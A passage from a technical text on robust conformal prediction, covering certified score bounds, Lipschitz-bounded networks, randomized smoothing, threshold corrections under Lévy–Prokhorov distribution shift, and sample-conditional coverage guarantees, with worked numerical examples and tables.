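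The formula can also be used without raising the threshold. Massena and colleagues keep the ordinary prediction sets and estimate how low their coverage can fall. They bound the largest score each point in a fresh sample can reach and count how many of these bounds stay within the threshold. After a statistical correction, this count gives a lower limit on coverage that holds for all values of ε at once, with a probability the user chooses. The sample must be fresh because the calibration data were already used to set the threshold. Massena and colleagues found an error similar to overfitting in an earlier guarantee of this kind by Gendler and colleagues.

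### Certified bounds on the largest score

Finding the largest score exactly requires maximizing a function of a neural network over a ball, which is often intractable. An upper bound is enough for the guarantee, but a loose bound makes the prediction sets larger. *Verifiably Robust Conformal Prediction* (Jeary, Hosseini and colleagues, 2024) gives two ways to use such bounds.

- **At calibration.** Replace each calibration score by an upper bound on the largest score within ε, then compute the threshold as usual. The corresponding bound for the clean test point is exchangeable with these numbers, so it is at or below the threshold with probability at least 1 − α. The score of the perturbed test point cannot exceed it.
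- **At test time.** Keep the ordinary threshold, but judge each label by a lower bound on its smallest score within ε of the input received. The clean input lies within ε of that input. If the ordinary set contains the true label for the clean input, the enlarged set therefore contains it for the perturbed one.

The calibration version computes one bound per calibration point and requires no extra work afterward, while the test-time version computes a new bound for every label of every new input.

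#### Network verification

Jeary and colleagues compute the bounds with verifiers, programs that work out which outputs a network can produce from a given set of inputs. The simplest verifiers pass intervals through the network layer by layer. If a neuron computes 2a − b, with a between 0.4 and 0.6 and b between 0.1 and 0.3, its output lies between 0.5 and 1.1. These intervals don't capture how the neurons' outputs depend on each other. If two neurons both output a, their difference is always 0, but interval arithmetic only places it between −0.2 and 0.2. Such errors accumulate over the layers. Complete verifiers find the exact range, but they need a lot of computation.

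This approach works for regression as well as classification, and with any norm the verifier supports, including the sup-norm, so a per-pixel noise limit needs no conversion by a factor of 388. It scales poorly, though. Massena and colleagues could not run it on ImageNet, and they had to train special networks to run it even on CIFAR-10, a benchmark of small photographs in ten classes. Zargarbashi and Bojchevski cite an average set size of about 4.45 labels for Jeary and colleagues' method on CIFAR-10 at a radius of 0.02, and their own method gives sets less than half as large at that radius. The two methods use different networks, so the comparison does not isolate the quality of the bounds.

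#### Lipschitz-bounded networks

A Lipschitz constant limits how much the score can change for a given change in the input, wherever that input lies. Computing the exact constant of a deep network is NP-hard, so no known algorithm does it efficiently for every network. Multiplying the constants of the layers gives an upper bound, but usually a very loose one. For ten layers that each have a constant of 1.5, the product is about 58.

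Massena and colleagues instead constrain the network's weights during training so that every layer has a Euclidean Lipschitz constant of 1, and the product is therefore also 1. They also keep the weight matrices close to orthogonal, which largely preserves distances and makes this bound fairly tight. To compute the score, they divide the label's logit by a temperature T, apply a sigmoid (an S-shaped function with values between 0 and 1), and subtract the result from 1. The sigmoid's slope is at most 1/4, so the score changes by at most ε/(4T), and the user raises the threshold by that amount. Correcting at calibration or at test time gives identical sets, because the correction is the same for every point.

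The method needs only one ordinary run of the network per image, but the network must be specially trained. On ImageNet, with a 90% target and ε = 0.02, the sets contained 111 of the 1,000 labels on average and had 97.4% coverage on the test images. An earlier method based on random noise returned all 1,000 labels in the same comparison. Still, few users could do much with a set of 111 labels.

#### Randomized smoothing

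Gendler and colleagues, who introduced robust conformal prediction in 2022, changed the score instead of analyzing the network. They used randomized smoothing, which averages the score over many copies of the input, each with Gaussian noise of standard deviation σ added to every coordinate. The noisy copies of two nearby images overlap heavily, so the images' average scores are close even if the original score changes sharply between them. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter had applied the same idea to ordinary classifiers in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (2019). They showed that if we know only how the classifier's outputs are distributed under the noise, the perturbations we can guarantee won't change the smoothed classifier's prediction form exactly a Euclidean ball.

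For a score between 0 and 1, the smoothed version is

s̃(x, y) = Φ⁻¹(average of s(x + N, y)),

where N is the noise and Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the standard normal distribution function Φ. As Yan, Romano and Weng (2024), in *Provably Robust Conformal Prediction with Improved Efficiency*, explain, s̃ has the Lipschitz constant 1/σ, so the threshold must rise by ε/σ. More noise reduces this correction but also makes the images harder to recognize.

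The average must be estimated from a finite number of noisy copies, and the original method did not account for the estimation error. Zargarbashi and Bojchevski report that correcting for it made the sets vacuous, and that later versions needed about 10,000 copies per image to keep the sets acceptably small.

Their own method replaces the average score with a simpler count. It admits a label if at least a share p of the noisy copies score at or below a cutoff, where p is 0.6 in their image experiments. Calibration chooses the cutoff that gives the target coverage on clean images. If an attacker moves the image by at most ε, the share of passing copies can fall from p to no less than

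Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − ε/σ).

For p = 0.6 and ε = σ, this is about 0.23, so the robust set includes every label for which at least 23% of the copies pass. The formula depends only on p and ε/σ, so one calculation is enough for all images. Estimating the share of copies that pass also takes fewer samples than estimating an average score, and on CIFAR-10 about 150 copies per image were enough.

*One Sample is Enough to Make Conformal Prediction Robust* (Zargarbashi, Akhondzadeh and Bojchevski, 2025) reduces the number of copies to one. The method adds noise once to every calibration and test image. The noisy images are still exchangeable, so the ordinary guarantee applies to them. A perturbation of size ε can lower an image's probability of coverage from β to no less than Φ(Φ⁻¹(β) − ε/σ). This function is convex in β, so the same bound holds for the average coverage over all images. Calibrating at the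 level Φ(Φ⁻¹(0.9) + ε/σ) therefore guarantees 90% coverage under attack. For ε = 0.25 and σ = 0.5, this level is 96.3%. The method thus accounts for a small perturbation of every image by using a higher quantile of the calibration scores, without adding a constant to the threshold.

The following table gives the average number of labels in the CIFAR-10 sets of both methods, for a 90% target and Euclidean radii.

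| Method | σ | ε = 0.06 | ε = 0.12 | ε = 0.25 | ε = 0.50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zargarbashi and Bojchevski, 2,000 copies | 0.25 | 1.84 | 1.95 | 2.39 | 3.48 |
| Zargarbashi and Bojchevski, 2,000 copies | 0.50 | 2.43 | 2.56 | 2.84 | 3.52 |
| Zargarbashi and colleagues, one copy | 0.25 | 2.16 | 2.65 | 4.18 | 10 |
| Zargarbashi and colleagues, one copy | 0.50 | 2.68 | 2.94 | 3.74 | 5.30 |

The entry of 10 is a vacuous set, caused by the small calibration sample. For ε = 0.5 and σ = 0.25, the calibration level is 99.95%. A finite threshold at that level requires more than 1,900 calibration images, and the experiment used about 205.

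With a large model, processing 5,000 ImageNet images took under three minutes using one copy, compared with almost six hours for the counting method with 128 copies. The counting method gives a stronger guarantee, though. Apart from a small allowance for sampling error, every image it covers when clean stays covered under attack. With one copy, coverage holds only on average over the noise, and an attacker who knows the noise in advance can break it. The sets also vary more from one run to the next.

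On ImageNet, the single-copy method's prediction sets averaged 14.0 labels at ε = 0.06, compared with 111 for the Lipschitz-bounded network at a third of that radius. Part of the difference may come from using different networks, but smoothing has the advantage of working with any network.

All these radii are small compared with sensor noise. If pixel values run from 0 to 1 and the noise is spread equally across them, a Euclidean radius of 0.25 lets each value in a CIFAR-10 image change by about one gray level out of 255. In an ImageNet-sized image, a radius of 0.06 lets each value change by about 1/25 of a gray level.

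## How far must the threshold rise under a Lévy–Prokhorov shift?

A Lipschitz constant or a certified bound limits how far a small perturbation can raise the score. Aolaritei and colleagues give two formulas that use this limit and an outlier fraction ρ to compute a threshold's lowest possible coverage under the shift and the threshold that restores the target coverage.

Let ε be in the units of the score, so that a user who starts from a radius in the data first multiplies it by the Lipschitz constant k. P is the distribution of the calibration scores, F is its cumulative distribution function, and Q stands for any distribution in the Lévy–Prokhorov ball (ε, ρ) around P. At a fixed threshold q, the worst-case coverage is

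min F_Q(q) = F(q − ε) − ρ,

or zero if the right-hand side is negative. If ρ is below α, the lowest threshold that gives every Q in the ball coverage of at least 1 − α is

t* = ((1 − α + ρ)-quantile of P) + ε.

As a running example, suppose the scores have an exponential distribution with mean 1, so that a score exceeds t with probability e^(−t). Take α = 0.1, ε = 0.1 and ρ = 0.02. Without a shift, the right threshold is the 0.9-quantile, ln 10 ≈ 2.303. Under the worst shift in the ball, coverage at this threshold falls to about 87%, and the threshold must rise to 2.626 to restore 90% coverage.

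### Why coverage cannot fall further

Take any Q in the ball and a coupling of a calibration score S₁ with a test score S₂ such that Prob(|S₁ − S₂| > ε) ≤ ρ. Now look only at the calibration scores at or below q − ε, whose share is F(q − ε). If the test score paired with one of them is at or below q, the prediction set contains the true label. If it is above q, the two scores are more than ε apart, and at most a fraction ρ of all pairs are that far apart. Hence

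F(q − ε) ≤ F_Q(q) + ρ,

which rearranges to the lower bound on coverage.

In the example, q − ε is 2.203, and 88.95% of scores (1 − 0.1 × e^0.1) are at or below it. The shift can move at most 2% of the mass from there to above 2.303, so coverage is at least 86.95%.

### A shift that does the full damage

To reach this bound, an adversary first moves every score up by ε. This lowers the share of scores at or below q from F(q) to F(q − ε), or from 90% to 88.95% in the example. The adversary then moves a mass ρ of scores from just below q to just above it, which lowers the share by another 2 percentage points. Only this mass has moved more than ε, so the resulting distribution is still in the ball.

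The scores in the slice don't have to go far. After the first move, the top 2% of the covered scores lie between 2.136 and 2.303, so pushing them just past 2.303 takes them at most about 0.27 from where they began. In the camera example, the wrong labels sent scores close to 1, but a score barely above the threshold is just as much of a miss. A user who could promise that no outlier moves further than 0.3 would therefore gain nothing here. (A limit on the average displacement is a different kind of promise and leads to a different formula.)

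The outliers always lower coverage by ρ. The small moves lower it by roughly ε times the density of scores just below the threshold. The exponential density at 2.303 is 0.1, so the estimated loss from the small moves is 0.1 × 0.1 = 1%, close to the exact 1.05%. If the density at the threshold were 1, the same small moves would lower coverage by about 10 percentage points, far more than the outliers would.

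### The threshold for the whole ball

A threshold t is high enough for every Q in the ball exactly when the worst-case coverage at t is at least 1 − α. By the first formula, this means

F(t − ε) ≥ 1 − α + ρ,

so t − ε must be at least the (1 − α + ρ)-quantile of P. The lowest such t is t*.

In the example, the 0.92-quantile is −ln 0.08, or 2.526, and adding 0.1 gives 2.626. If the score is the absolute error of a regression model, every prediction interval becomes 14% wider.

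Aolaritei and colleagues prove the second formula separately, with a construction much like the one above. They move all the scores up by ε, then move the slice of scores between the new 0.9-quantile (2.403) and 0.92-quantile (2.626) to its upper end. This leaves a gap with exactly 90% of the mass below it. The 0.9-quantile is still 2.403, because a quantile is the smallest value with enough mass at or below it. They therefore start the slice slightly lower, so that a little less than 90% of the mass lies below the gap and the quantile jumps to the gap's upper end. As this adjustment shrinks, the quantile approaches 2.626.

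An adversary can also reach 2.626 exactly by moving every score up by ε and then sending the lowest 2% to a very high value M. The coverage is then F(t − ε) − ρ for every threshold t below M at which the bound is positive, so this one distribution is the worst in the ball for all those thresholds.

The outlier fraction ρ requires a level correction, which means taking a higher quantile of the calibration scores. The local radius ε requires a value correction, which means adding a constant, in the units of the score, to that quantile. Long and colleagues use the same distinction to compare corrections for sampling error.

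A value correction always adds ε to the threshold, but the effect of a level correction depends on the tail of the score distribution. Moving from the 0.9- to the 0.92-quantile raises the threshold by about 2% for scores spread evenly between 0 and 1 (from 0.9 to 0.92), about 10% for the exponential scores, and 25% for a heavy-tailed score that exceeds t with probability 1/t (from 10 to 12.5).

If the shift is milder than the user allowed for, coverage exceeds the target. At a threshold of 2.626, coverage is 92.8% with no shift, 92% if every score rises by 0.1 but there are no outliers, and 90.8% if there are outliers but no small moves.

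In the camera example, the threshold without a shift was 0.83, the 901st of a thousand scores, and the ball was (0.05, 0.02). If the score twenty places up the list is 0.86, the corrected threshold is 0.86 + 0.05 = 0.91, which admits every label with an estimated probability of at least 9%. The photograph's prediction set now includes "mink", at 12%, along with "fox squirrel" and "marmot".

### Small moves only, or outliers only

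For the W∞ ball (ρ = 0), the threshold is the ordinary quantile plus ε. For the total-variation ball (ε = 0), it is a higher quantile with nothing added. Cauchois and colleagues had already proved a similar guarantee for total variation, which is an f-divergence. For the exponential scores, the results are as follows.

| Neighborhood | ε | ρ | Worst coverage at 2.303 | Threshold for 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
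| No shift | 0 | 0 | 90.0% | 2.303 |
| W∞ ball | 0.1 | 0 | 88.9% | 2.403 |
| Total-variation ball | 0 | 0.02 | 88.0% | 2.526 |
| Lévy–Prokhorov ball | 0.1 | 0.02 | 86.9% | 2.626 |

The corrections simply add up: 0.1 for the small moves and 0.223 for the outliers.

Using one parameter to cover the kind of shift the other is meant for can raise the threshold far more than necessary. Suppose every score rises by exactly 0.1 and the user has only a total-variation ball. About 9.5% of the original scores lie below 0.1, where no shifted score can lie, and this is exactly the total variation distance between the two distributions. The user must therefore set ρ = 0.095, which raises the threshold to 5.33. Correcting for the change in score values instead would give a threshold of 2.403. If 2% of the scores are also outliers, the total variation distance can exceed 10%, and then no finite threshold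 guarantees the required coverage.

### From the distribution to a thousand scores

The formula for t* uses a quantile of P, but in practice we have only n scores drawn from P. Suppose the user takes the k-th smallest of them and adds ε. For every test distribution in the ball, the coverage is then at least

k/(n + 1) − ρ.

The proof by Aolaritei and colleagues has three steps.

1. Hold the calibration sample fixed. The threshold T is then a fixed number, the k-th smallest score plus ε, and coverage is F_Q(T).
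2. By the bound on worst-case coverage, F_Q(T) ≥ F(T − ε) − ρ. Subtracting ε from T leaves the k-th smallest score itself, so ε disappears from the bound.
3. Average over calibration samples. F at the k-th smallest score is the probability that one more draw from P would be no larger than that score. By the rank argument for ordinary conformal prediction, this probability averages at least k/(n + 1).

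Because ε disappears in the second step, it does not affect the guaranteed minimum coverage, but it can affect the actual coverage. In the exponential example with ρ = 0.02 and no shift, increasing ε from 0 to 0.1 raises coverage from 92% to 92.8%. Aolaritei and colleagues remark that ε affects only the size of the prediction sets and not their coverage, which is true only of the guaranteed minimum.

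Their theorem takes k = ⌈n(1 − α + ρ)⌉. With n = 1000 this is the 920th score, and the guarantee is 920/1001 − 0.02, or 89.91%, just short of the target. To guarantee 1 − α, we need k/(n + 1) to be at least 1 − α + ρ, so the smallest rank that works is

k = ⌈(n + 1)(1 − α + ρ)⌉.

For a thousand scores this is the 921st, and the guarantee is 90.01%.

Ordinary split conformal prediction uses this same rank for an error rate of α − ρ. The method therefore runs the ordinary procedure, with the same model and score, at a target of 92% instead of 90%, and then adds 0.1 to the threshold.

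The 921st smallest of a thousand exponential scores averages 2.532, so the corrected threshold averages 2.632. The ideal threshold is 2.626, so with this much data, not knowing P raises the threshold by only about 0.006 on average, far less than the shift does.

The guarantee is also nearly tight. Suppose the test distribution is the calibration distribution with its lowest 2% of scores moved to a very high value M. If the calibration distribution is continuous, average coverage is 921/1001 − 0.02, apart from the negligible chance that the threshold exceeds M. So no proof could guarantee noticeably higher coverage for the same threshold.

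#### The published corollary

To reach the target, Aolaritei and colleagues state a corollary that replaces α in the threshold by a slightly smaller error rate,

α + (α − ρ − 2)/n.

With n = 1000 this is 0.09808. The threshold then uses the 0.92192-quantile of the calibration scores, which is the 922nd smallest.

The rank must be at least (n + 1)(1 − α + ρ). Rounding this number up is enough, but the proof adds 1 first, so the corollary always takes one rank more than necessary. Even when ε = ρ = 0, it uses the 902nd score, whereas ordinary conformal prediction uses the 901st.

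With a thousand scores, the difference hardly matters. In the exponential example, the 922nd score is on average 0.013 above the 921st. With a hundred scores, the two candidates are the 93rd and the 94th, which are 0.14 apart on average, more than the whole correction for small moves. The smallest sample that gives a finite threshold also doubles, from 12 scores to 24.

#### Using certified bounds instead of a constant

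A user who has a certified bound on the largest score within the data radius of each calibration point can use the 921st smallest of the thousand bounds as the threshold, without adding anything to it. The third step of the proof applies to the bounds as it did to the scores, and the outliers again reduce coverage by at most ρ.

### What the theorem assumes

The calibration scores must be independent draws from P. Aolaritei and colleagues assume only that they are exchangeable, which is too weak here. For example, a thousand copies of a single draw from a continuous P are exchangeable, but every quantile of the sample equals that draw. An independent test score from P exceeds it half the time, so coverage is 50% even without a shift. Ordinary conformal prediction avoids this problem by requiring the test score to be exchangeable with the calibration scores, so the test score in this example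 would be another copy.

The theorem also requires the test point to be independent of the calibration sample, but the proof holds under a weaker condition. Its second step applies to every Q in the ball at once, so an adversary could compute the threshold from the calibration scores before choosing Q. Coverage would still average at least 90%, as long as Q always lies in the ball.

The last assumption is that the test distribution lies in the ball centered on P, the true distribution of the calibration scores, rather than on the thousand observed scores. The choice of rank already allows for the difference between the sample and P, but only on average over calibration samples. A two-level guarantee would protect users whose own sample is unlucky.

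### Only half-lines matter

The test distribution does not strictly have to lie in the ball. The proof uses only the inequality

F_Q(q) ≥ F(q − ε) − ρ for every q,

which compares the probabilities of half-lines, as Lévy's metric does. Distributions can satisfy it while being far from P in the Lévy–Prokhorov sense. In the earlier example of odd and even numbers, suppose the calibration scores are equally likely to be any of the odd numbers from 1 to 199, and every test score is one higher. The total variation distance is 1, but a level correction with ρ = 0.01 is enough. Any shift that only lowers the scores satisfies the inequality with no correction at all.

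The inequality also covers Huber's model of gross errors, in which the replacements are random. Loh (2023) notes in *Robust statistics* that every cumulative distribution function in this model stays within ρ of the original. The level correction for total variation therefore works too, but is slightly larger than necessary. Under random replacement, coverage is at least (1 − ρ)F(q), so the threshold can be the quantile at level (1 − α)/(1 − ρ). For the exponential scores with ρ = 0.02 and ε = 0, the threshold is 2.506, compared with 2.526 for the total-variation ball.

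In robust statistics, the furthest that such errors can push an estimate is called its maximum bias. The formula for t* also holds at other levels, so it gives the maximum bias of a quantile. With 2% outliers and no small moves, the median of the exponential scores can rise by at most 0.04, from 0.69 to 0.73, whereas the 0.9-quantile can rise by 0.22. The median is known for being robust because it lies in the middle of the data, where the scores are dense. Conformal prediction has to use a quantile in the tail, where scores are sparser, and in this example the same outliers can move it more than five times as far.

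### When the outlier fraction reaches α

As ρ approaches α, the level 1 − α + ρ approaches 1, and the threshold moves toward the most extreme scores. The following table shows this for the exponential scores with α = 0.1 and ε = 0.1. The last column gives the smallest calibration sample size n for which the rank ⌈(n + 1)(1 − α + ρ)⌉ is at most n.

| ρ | Threshold | Coverage if there is no shift | Smallest calibration sample |
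|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.40 | 91.0% | 9 |
| 0.02 | 2.63 | 92.8% | 12 |
| 0.05 | 3.10 | 95.5% | 19 |
| 0.08 | 4.01 | 98.2% | 49 |
| 0.09 | 4.71 | 99.1% | 99 |
| 0.099 | 7.01 | 99.9% | 999 |

For exponential scores, increasing the outlier share ρ from 0% to 2% raises the threshold by 0.22. Increasing ρ from 8% to 9% raises the threshold by 0.69, because it halves the remaining error allowance α − ρ, and each halving adds ln 2 to the threshold.

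If ρ is greater than α, the adversary can move more than a tenth of the mass to any score. It can place that mass above any finite threshold, so coverage can fall below 90%. The worst-case quantile is therefore infinite, and the prediction set includes every label. For a score with a maximum, such as one minus a probability, the threshold rises to that maximum, and the set again includes every label.

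In general, an informative prediction set cannot guarantee coverage above 1 − ρ. If 2% of labels are wrong, a 90% target is easily achievable, but a 99% target is impossible regardless of model quality or calibration sample size.

The case ρ = α is more delicate. Aolaritei and colleagues remark that for every ρ ≥ α the worst-case quantile equals the 1-quantile of P, the highest score that P can produce. For ρ > α this is wrong whenever P is bounded but scores can be arbitrarily large, because the true value is infinite. They themselves construct distributions whose quantiles grow without limit. They start with scores spread evenly between 0 and 1, move the top share ρ to a distant point n, and conclude that the (1 − α)-quantile is at least n.

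This conclusion holds for ρ > α but fails for ρ = α. Exactly 90% of the mass then stays at or below 0.9, so the 0.9-quantile is 0.9, however far the rest moves. The same problem arose with the gap in the earlier construction. No other distribution in the ball has an unbounded quantile either, because the worst-case coverage at t is F(t − ε) − α, which equals 1 − α once F(t − ε) = 1. The threshold for ρ = α is therefore the highest score P can produce, plus ε. For the evenly spread scores this is 1 + ε, so the remark is correct only if ε = 0. Exponential scores have no highest value, so their threshold is infinite.

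When ρ = α, the method uses the (n + 1)-th smallest of n scores as its threshold. No such score exists, and the highest possible score can't be determined from a calibration sample, so the threshold is infinite for any P. A user could instead take the largest calibration score and add ε. With a thousand scores, this guarantees coverage of 1000/1001 − 0.1, or 89.9%, only a tenth of a percentage point below the 90% target. But the largest of a thousand exponential scores averages about 7.5, which makes the prediction intervals more than three times as wide as the ordinary ones, and intervals that wide may be of little use.

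## Does the guarantee hold for the calibration sample actually drawn?

Taking the 921st smallest of a thousand scores and adding ε guarantees 90% coverage on average over calibration samples. But a user draws only one sample and applies its threshold to every later prediction. If the scores in that sample are unusually low, the threshold is too low, and coverage stays below 90% until the user recalibrates.

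### How much coverage varies between samples

Without a shift, coverage for a fixed calibration sample is F(T), where the threshold T is the k-th smallest score. If the scores are continuous, applying F to each one gives a uniform random number between 0 and 1, so coverage has the distribution of the k-th smallest of n such numbers. This is the Beta distribution with parameters k and n + 1 − k, regardless of the model, the data or the score. Angelopoulos and colleagues show that if there are ties, this distribution is a lower bound on coverage.

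When the threshold is the 901st of a thousand scores, this distribution has a mean of 90.01% and a standard deviation of 0.95 percentage points. Angelopoulos and Bates describe the typical range as 88 to 92%. Because the mean is almost exactly the target and the distribution is nearly symmetric, about 48% of calibration samples give coverage below 90%. More data makes the shortfall smaller but hardly less frequent. With ten thousand scores, the standard deviation falls to 0.3 points, but nearly half of all samples still give coverage below 90%.

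With little data, the shortfall can be large. For n = 100, about 6% of calibration samples give coverage below 85%. For n = 9, where the threshold is the largest score, 13% give coverage below 80%. *Reliable Statistical Guarantees for Conformal Predictors with Small Datasets* (Sánchez-Domínguez, Lacasa and colleagues, 2025) points out that such small samples are common in engineering. A model that predicts stresses in an aircraft may need separate calibration for each region of the structure, so even a large dataset can leave few points per region.

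### Two probabilities instead of one

Vovk (2012), in *Conditional validity of inductive conformal predictors*, proposed a guarantee with two separate probabilities. For a test distribution Q, it reads

Prob(F_Q(T) ≥ 1 − α) ≥ 1 − δ.

The outer probability is over the draw of the calibration sample, and F_Q(T) is the coverage that this sample's threshold achieves on new test points. With α = 0.1 and δ = 0.05, this two-level guarantee requires at least 95% of calibration samples to give coverage of 90% or more. δ limits how often the procedure fails, much as a confidence level does for an interval estimate. If the threshold must be finite and work for every P, δ can't be zero, because any finite sample may contain no scores from the upper tail.

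Long and colleagues prove that a two-level guarantee implies average coverage of at least (1 − α)(1 − δ), which is 85.5% here. This bound is lower than the ordinary guarantee of 90% because the proof uses zero as the coverage for every calibration sample that misses the target. The corrected conformal thresholds below use a higher rank than the ordinary method, so their average coverage is above 90%.

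### Choosing a higher rank

Let q be the true 0.9-quantile of the scores. The k-th smallest calibration score is too low exactly when at least k of the n scores fall below q. Each score falls below q independently with probability 0.9, so the number B of scores below q has a binomial distribution, and the procedure fails with probability P(B ≥ k). The best rank is the smallest k that keeps this probability at or below δ. For n = 1000 and δ = 0.05, that is the 916th score. Choosing k this way is the exact beta-tail correction, since P(B ≥ k) is also the probability that a Beta variable with parameters k and n + 1 − k is below 0.9. Vovk notes that the correction also follows from classical results on tolerance regions.

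Finding the exact rank takes a computer or a table. Hoeffding's inequality gives a simpler formula. It bounds the probability that the share of scores below q exceeds its expected value by γ or more by exp(−2nγ²). Setting this bound equal to δ gives

γ = √(ln(1/δ)/(2n)),

and the threshold is the quantile of the calibration scores at level 1 − α + γ. With a thousand scores, γ is 0.039. Long and colleagues add an infinite score to the sample before taking the quantile, which makes the threshold the 940th score.

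Hoeffding's bound is loose because it ignores the variance of the count, which is small when α is small. Duchi (2025), in *A Few Observations on Sample-Conditional Coverage in Conformal Prediction*, proves that the shortfall is of order √(α(1 − α)/n), and no better order is possible, by the central limit theorem. For an uncorrected threshold from a thousand scores, Duchi's explicit bound puts coverage above 87.2% for 95% of samples, compared with 86.1% from Hoeffding's inequality and a true figure of about 88.3%. Vovk also gives a correction that accounts for the variance, √(2α ln(1/δ)/n) + 2 ln(1/δ)/n, which Long and colleagues call a Bernstein bound.

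The choice of bound matters most when data are scarce. Long and colleagues calculated the smallest calibration sample that gives a finite threshold for δ = 0.05:

| Error rate α | Exact | Hoeffding | Bernstein |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 29 | 170 | 172 |
| 0.05 | 59 | 639 | 343 |
| 0.01 | 299 | 15,178 | 1,712 |

The exact entries are easy to check. Even the largest of n scores is below the 0.9-quantile with probability 0.9ⁿ, which first drops below 5% at n = 29. Ordinary conformal prediction needs only nine scores for the same α.

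### Adding the shift

Long and colleagues extend the guarantee to shifted data. For a W∞ shift of radius ε, it is enough to add ε to any of the corrected thresholds. For the Lévy–Prokhorov ball (ε, ρ) with ρ < α, they take the quantile of the calibration scores at level

1 − α + ρ + √(ln(1/δ)/(2n))

and add ε. The proof has two steps.

1. Apply the result without a shift to the smaller error rate α − ρ. With probability at least 1 − δ, the calibration sample gives a quantile q̂ with F(q̂) ≥ 1 − α + ρ.
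2. For every such sample and every Q in the ball, the bound on worst-case coverage gives F_Q(q̂ + ε) ≥ F(q̂) − ρ ≥ 1 − α.

Only the first step involves randomness, so if a calibration sample passes it, the guarantee holds for every distribution in the ball at once. Long and colleagues state the Lévy–Prokhorov theorem with the Hoeffding term, but the same proof works with the exact rank for the error rate α − ρ.

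The difference is large. The next table shows average thresholds for 1,000 exponential scores, with α = 0.1, δ = 0.05, ε = 0.1 and ρ = 0.02.

| Guarantee | Rank, no shift | Threshold, no shift | Rank, with shift | Threshold, with shift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| On average over samples | 901 | 2.31 | 921 | 2.63 |
| Two-level, exact | 916 | 2.47 | 935 | 2.83 |
| Two-level, Hoeffding | 940 | 2.81 | 960 | 3.31 |

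Protecting against the shift raises the ordinary threshold by 0.32. The exact correction for an unlucky calibration sample adds another 0.19. The Hoeffding correction would instead add 0.67, more than twice the increase for the shift.

Outliers also increase the amount of data needed, because they reduce the allowed error rate from α to α − ρ. For ρ = 0.02, the smallest usable sample rises from 29 to 36 scores with the exact rank and from 170 to 259 with Hoeffding's inequality. For ρ = 0.09, the allowed error rate is 0.01, as in the last row of the earlier table, so the exact rank needs 299 scores and Hoeffding's inequality needs 15,178.

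In *Sharp training-conditional coverage for conformal prediction under covariate shift*, Pournaderi (2026) obtains the same kind of guarantee for reweighting under covariate shift by raising the level of the weighted quantile.

### A ball around the observed scores

Distributionally robust optimization is another way to account for the finite sample. It centers a W∞ ball on the empirical distribution, which gives each of the n observed scores mass 1/n, rather than on the unknown distribution P as before. If the ball's radius r is large enough to include P for at least 95% of calibration samples, the ordinary empirical quantile plus r satisfies the two-level guarantee. The correction for sampling error is then a value correction, like the one for small moves.

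How large must r be? On a line, the W∞ distance between two distributions is the largest difference between their quantiles at any level. Liu, Liu and Lu (2018), in *On the rate of convergence of empirical measure in ∞-Wasserstein distance*, use this fact to bound the distance for distributions on the interval from 0 to 1. By the Dvoretzky–Kiefer–Wolfowitz inequality, the empirical and true cumulative distribution functions differ by at most √(ln(2/δ)/(2n)) everywhere, with probability at least 1 − δ. If the density of the scores is at least m throughout their range, the true quantile rises by at most 1/m per unit of level. The quantiles therefore differ by at most

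r = (1/m)√(ln(2/δ)/(2n)).

Long and colleagues use this radius for scores on any bounded interval. To handle a Lévy–Prokhorov shift as well, they take the empirical quantile at level 1 − α + ρ and add r + ε to it.

The difficulty is that m must bound the density from below over the whole range, including regions where the sample contains few or no scores, so the data provide little information about it. Many densities have no positive lower bound. The normal and exponential densities approach zero in the tails, and others fall to zero at the ends of a bounded range.

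A gap in the middle of the score distribution is just as bad. Liu and colleagues consider scores spread evenly over the lowest and highest thirds of the unit interval, with none in between. A random sample rarely puts exactly half its scores on each side. When it doesn't, some mass has to cross the gap, so the W∞ distance between the sample and the distribution is at least 1/3, however large the sample is. The gap doesn't matter for the 0.9-quantile, but W∞ compares quantiles at every level.

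Users therefore usually choose r by validation or treat it as a tuning parameter. Long and colleagues note that this loses the two-level guarantee for P, because nothing shows that P lies in the ball often enough. For any r and any calibration sample, the threshold still achieves the target coverage for every distribution within r of the observed scores, because no quantile in the ball exceeds the empirical quantile by more than r.

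A conformal threshold also has this uniform coverage, although Long and colleagues count it as an advantage over conformal prediction. A threshold that exceeds the empirical quantile by 0.16 covers every distribution within 0.16 of the observed scores.

They also recommend the Wasserstein threshold for samples too small to give a finite conformal threshold. With a certified radius, however, the Wasserstein threshold is seldom useful for such samples. If the scores lie in an interval of length L, their density cannot exceed 1/L everywhere, so m is at most 1/L. For n = 28 and δ = 0.05, r is therefore at least 26% of the range. If the scores are uniform, the 0.9-quantile plus r typically exceeds the highest possible score until n reaches about 185, whereas the exact conformal threshold is finite from n = 29.

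### From levels to values

We can compare the two kinds of correction by converting one into the other. Raising the level of a quantile by a small amount γ raises its value by about γ/f, where f is the density of the scores at that quantile. At the 0.9-quantile, f is 1 for uniform scores and 0.1 for exponential ones, so the same small level correction raises the exponential threshold about ten times as much.

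The conformal correction depends on the density near the threshold, while the certified radius depends on the lowest density anywhere. Because m cannot exceed the density at the threshold, Long and colleagues conclude that the certified radius always gives the larger correction in large samples.

A tuned radius can be smaller. The table below gives average thresholds for a thousand scores, with α = 0.1 and δ = 0.05. Long and colleagues simulated the Hoeffding and tuned thresholds, and the other two columns follow from the formulas above. The truncated normal distribution is a standard normal cut off at −1 and 1.

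| Scores | True 0.9-quantile | Certified r | Hoeffding | Tuned r | Exact rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform | 0.900 | 0.942 | 0.939 | 0.931 | 0.915 |
| Truncated normal | 0.749 | 0.868 | 0.841 | 0.810 | 0.784 |
| Normal | 1.282 | none | 1.550 | 1.404 | 1.37 |
| Exponential | 2.303 | none | 2.800 | 2.483 | 2.47 |

Long and colleagues infer that a well-chosen radius can be tighter than the Hoeffding and Bernstein corrections, especially where the upper tail is sparse. But the exact rank needs no tuning and gives a lower threshold than the tuned radius in all four cases. Long and colleagues could also check that each tuned radius was large enough to reach the required success rate at every sample size tested, by drawing 500 fresh samples from a known distribution. Real users can't make this check because they don't know the distribution.

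A loose level correction raises the threshold more when scores have heavy tails. The earlier score that exceeds t with probability 1/t has a 0.9-quantile of 10. With a thousand scores, the Hoeffding correction moves the threshold to about 16, and the exact one moves it to about 12. Adding a constant r instead doesn't avoid the problem, because the empirical quantile fluctuates more where scores are sparse. Its standard deviation is roughly √(α(1 − α)/n)/f, so an adequate r must also grow as the density f falls.

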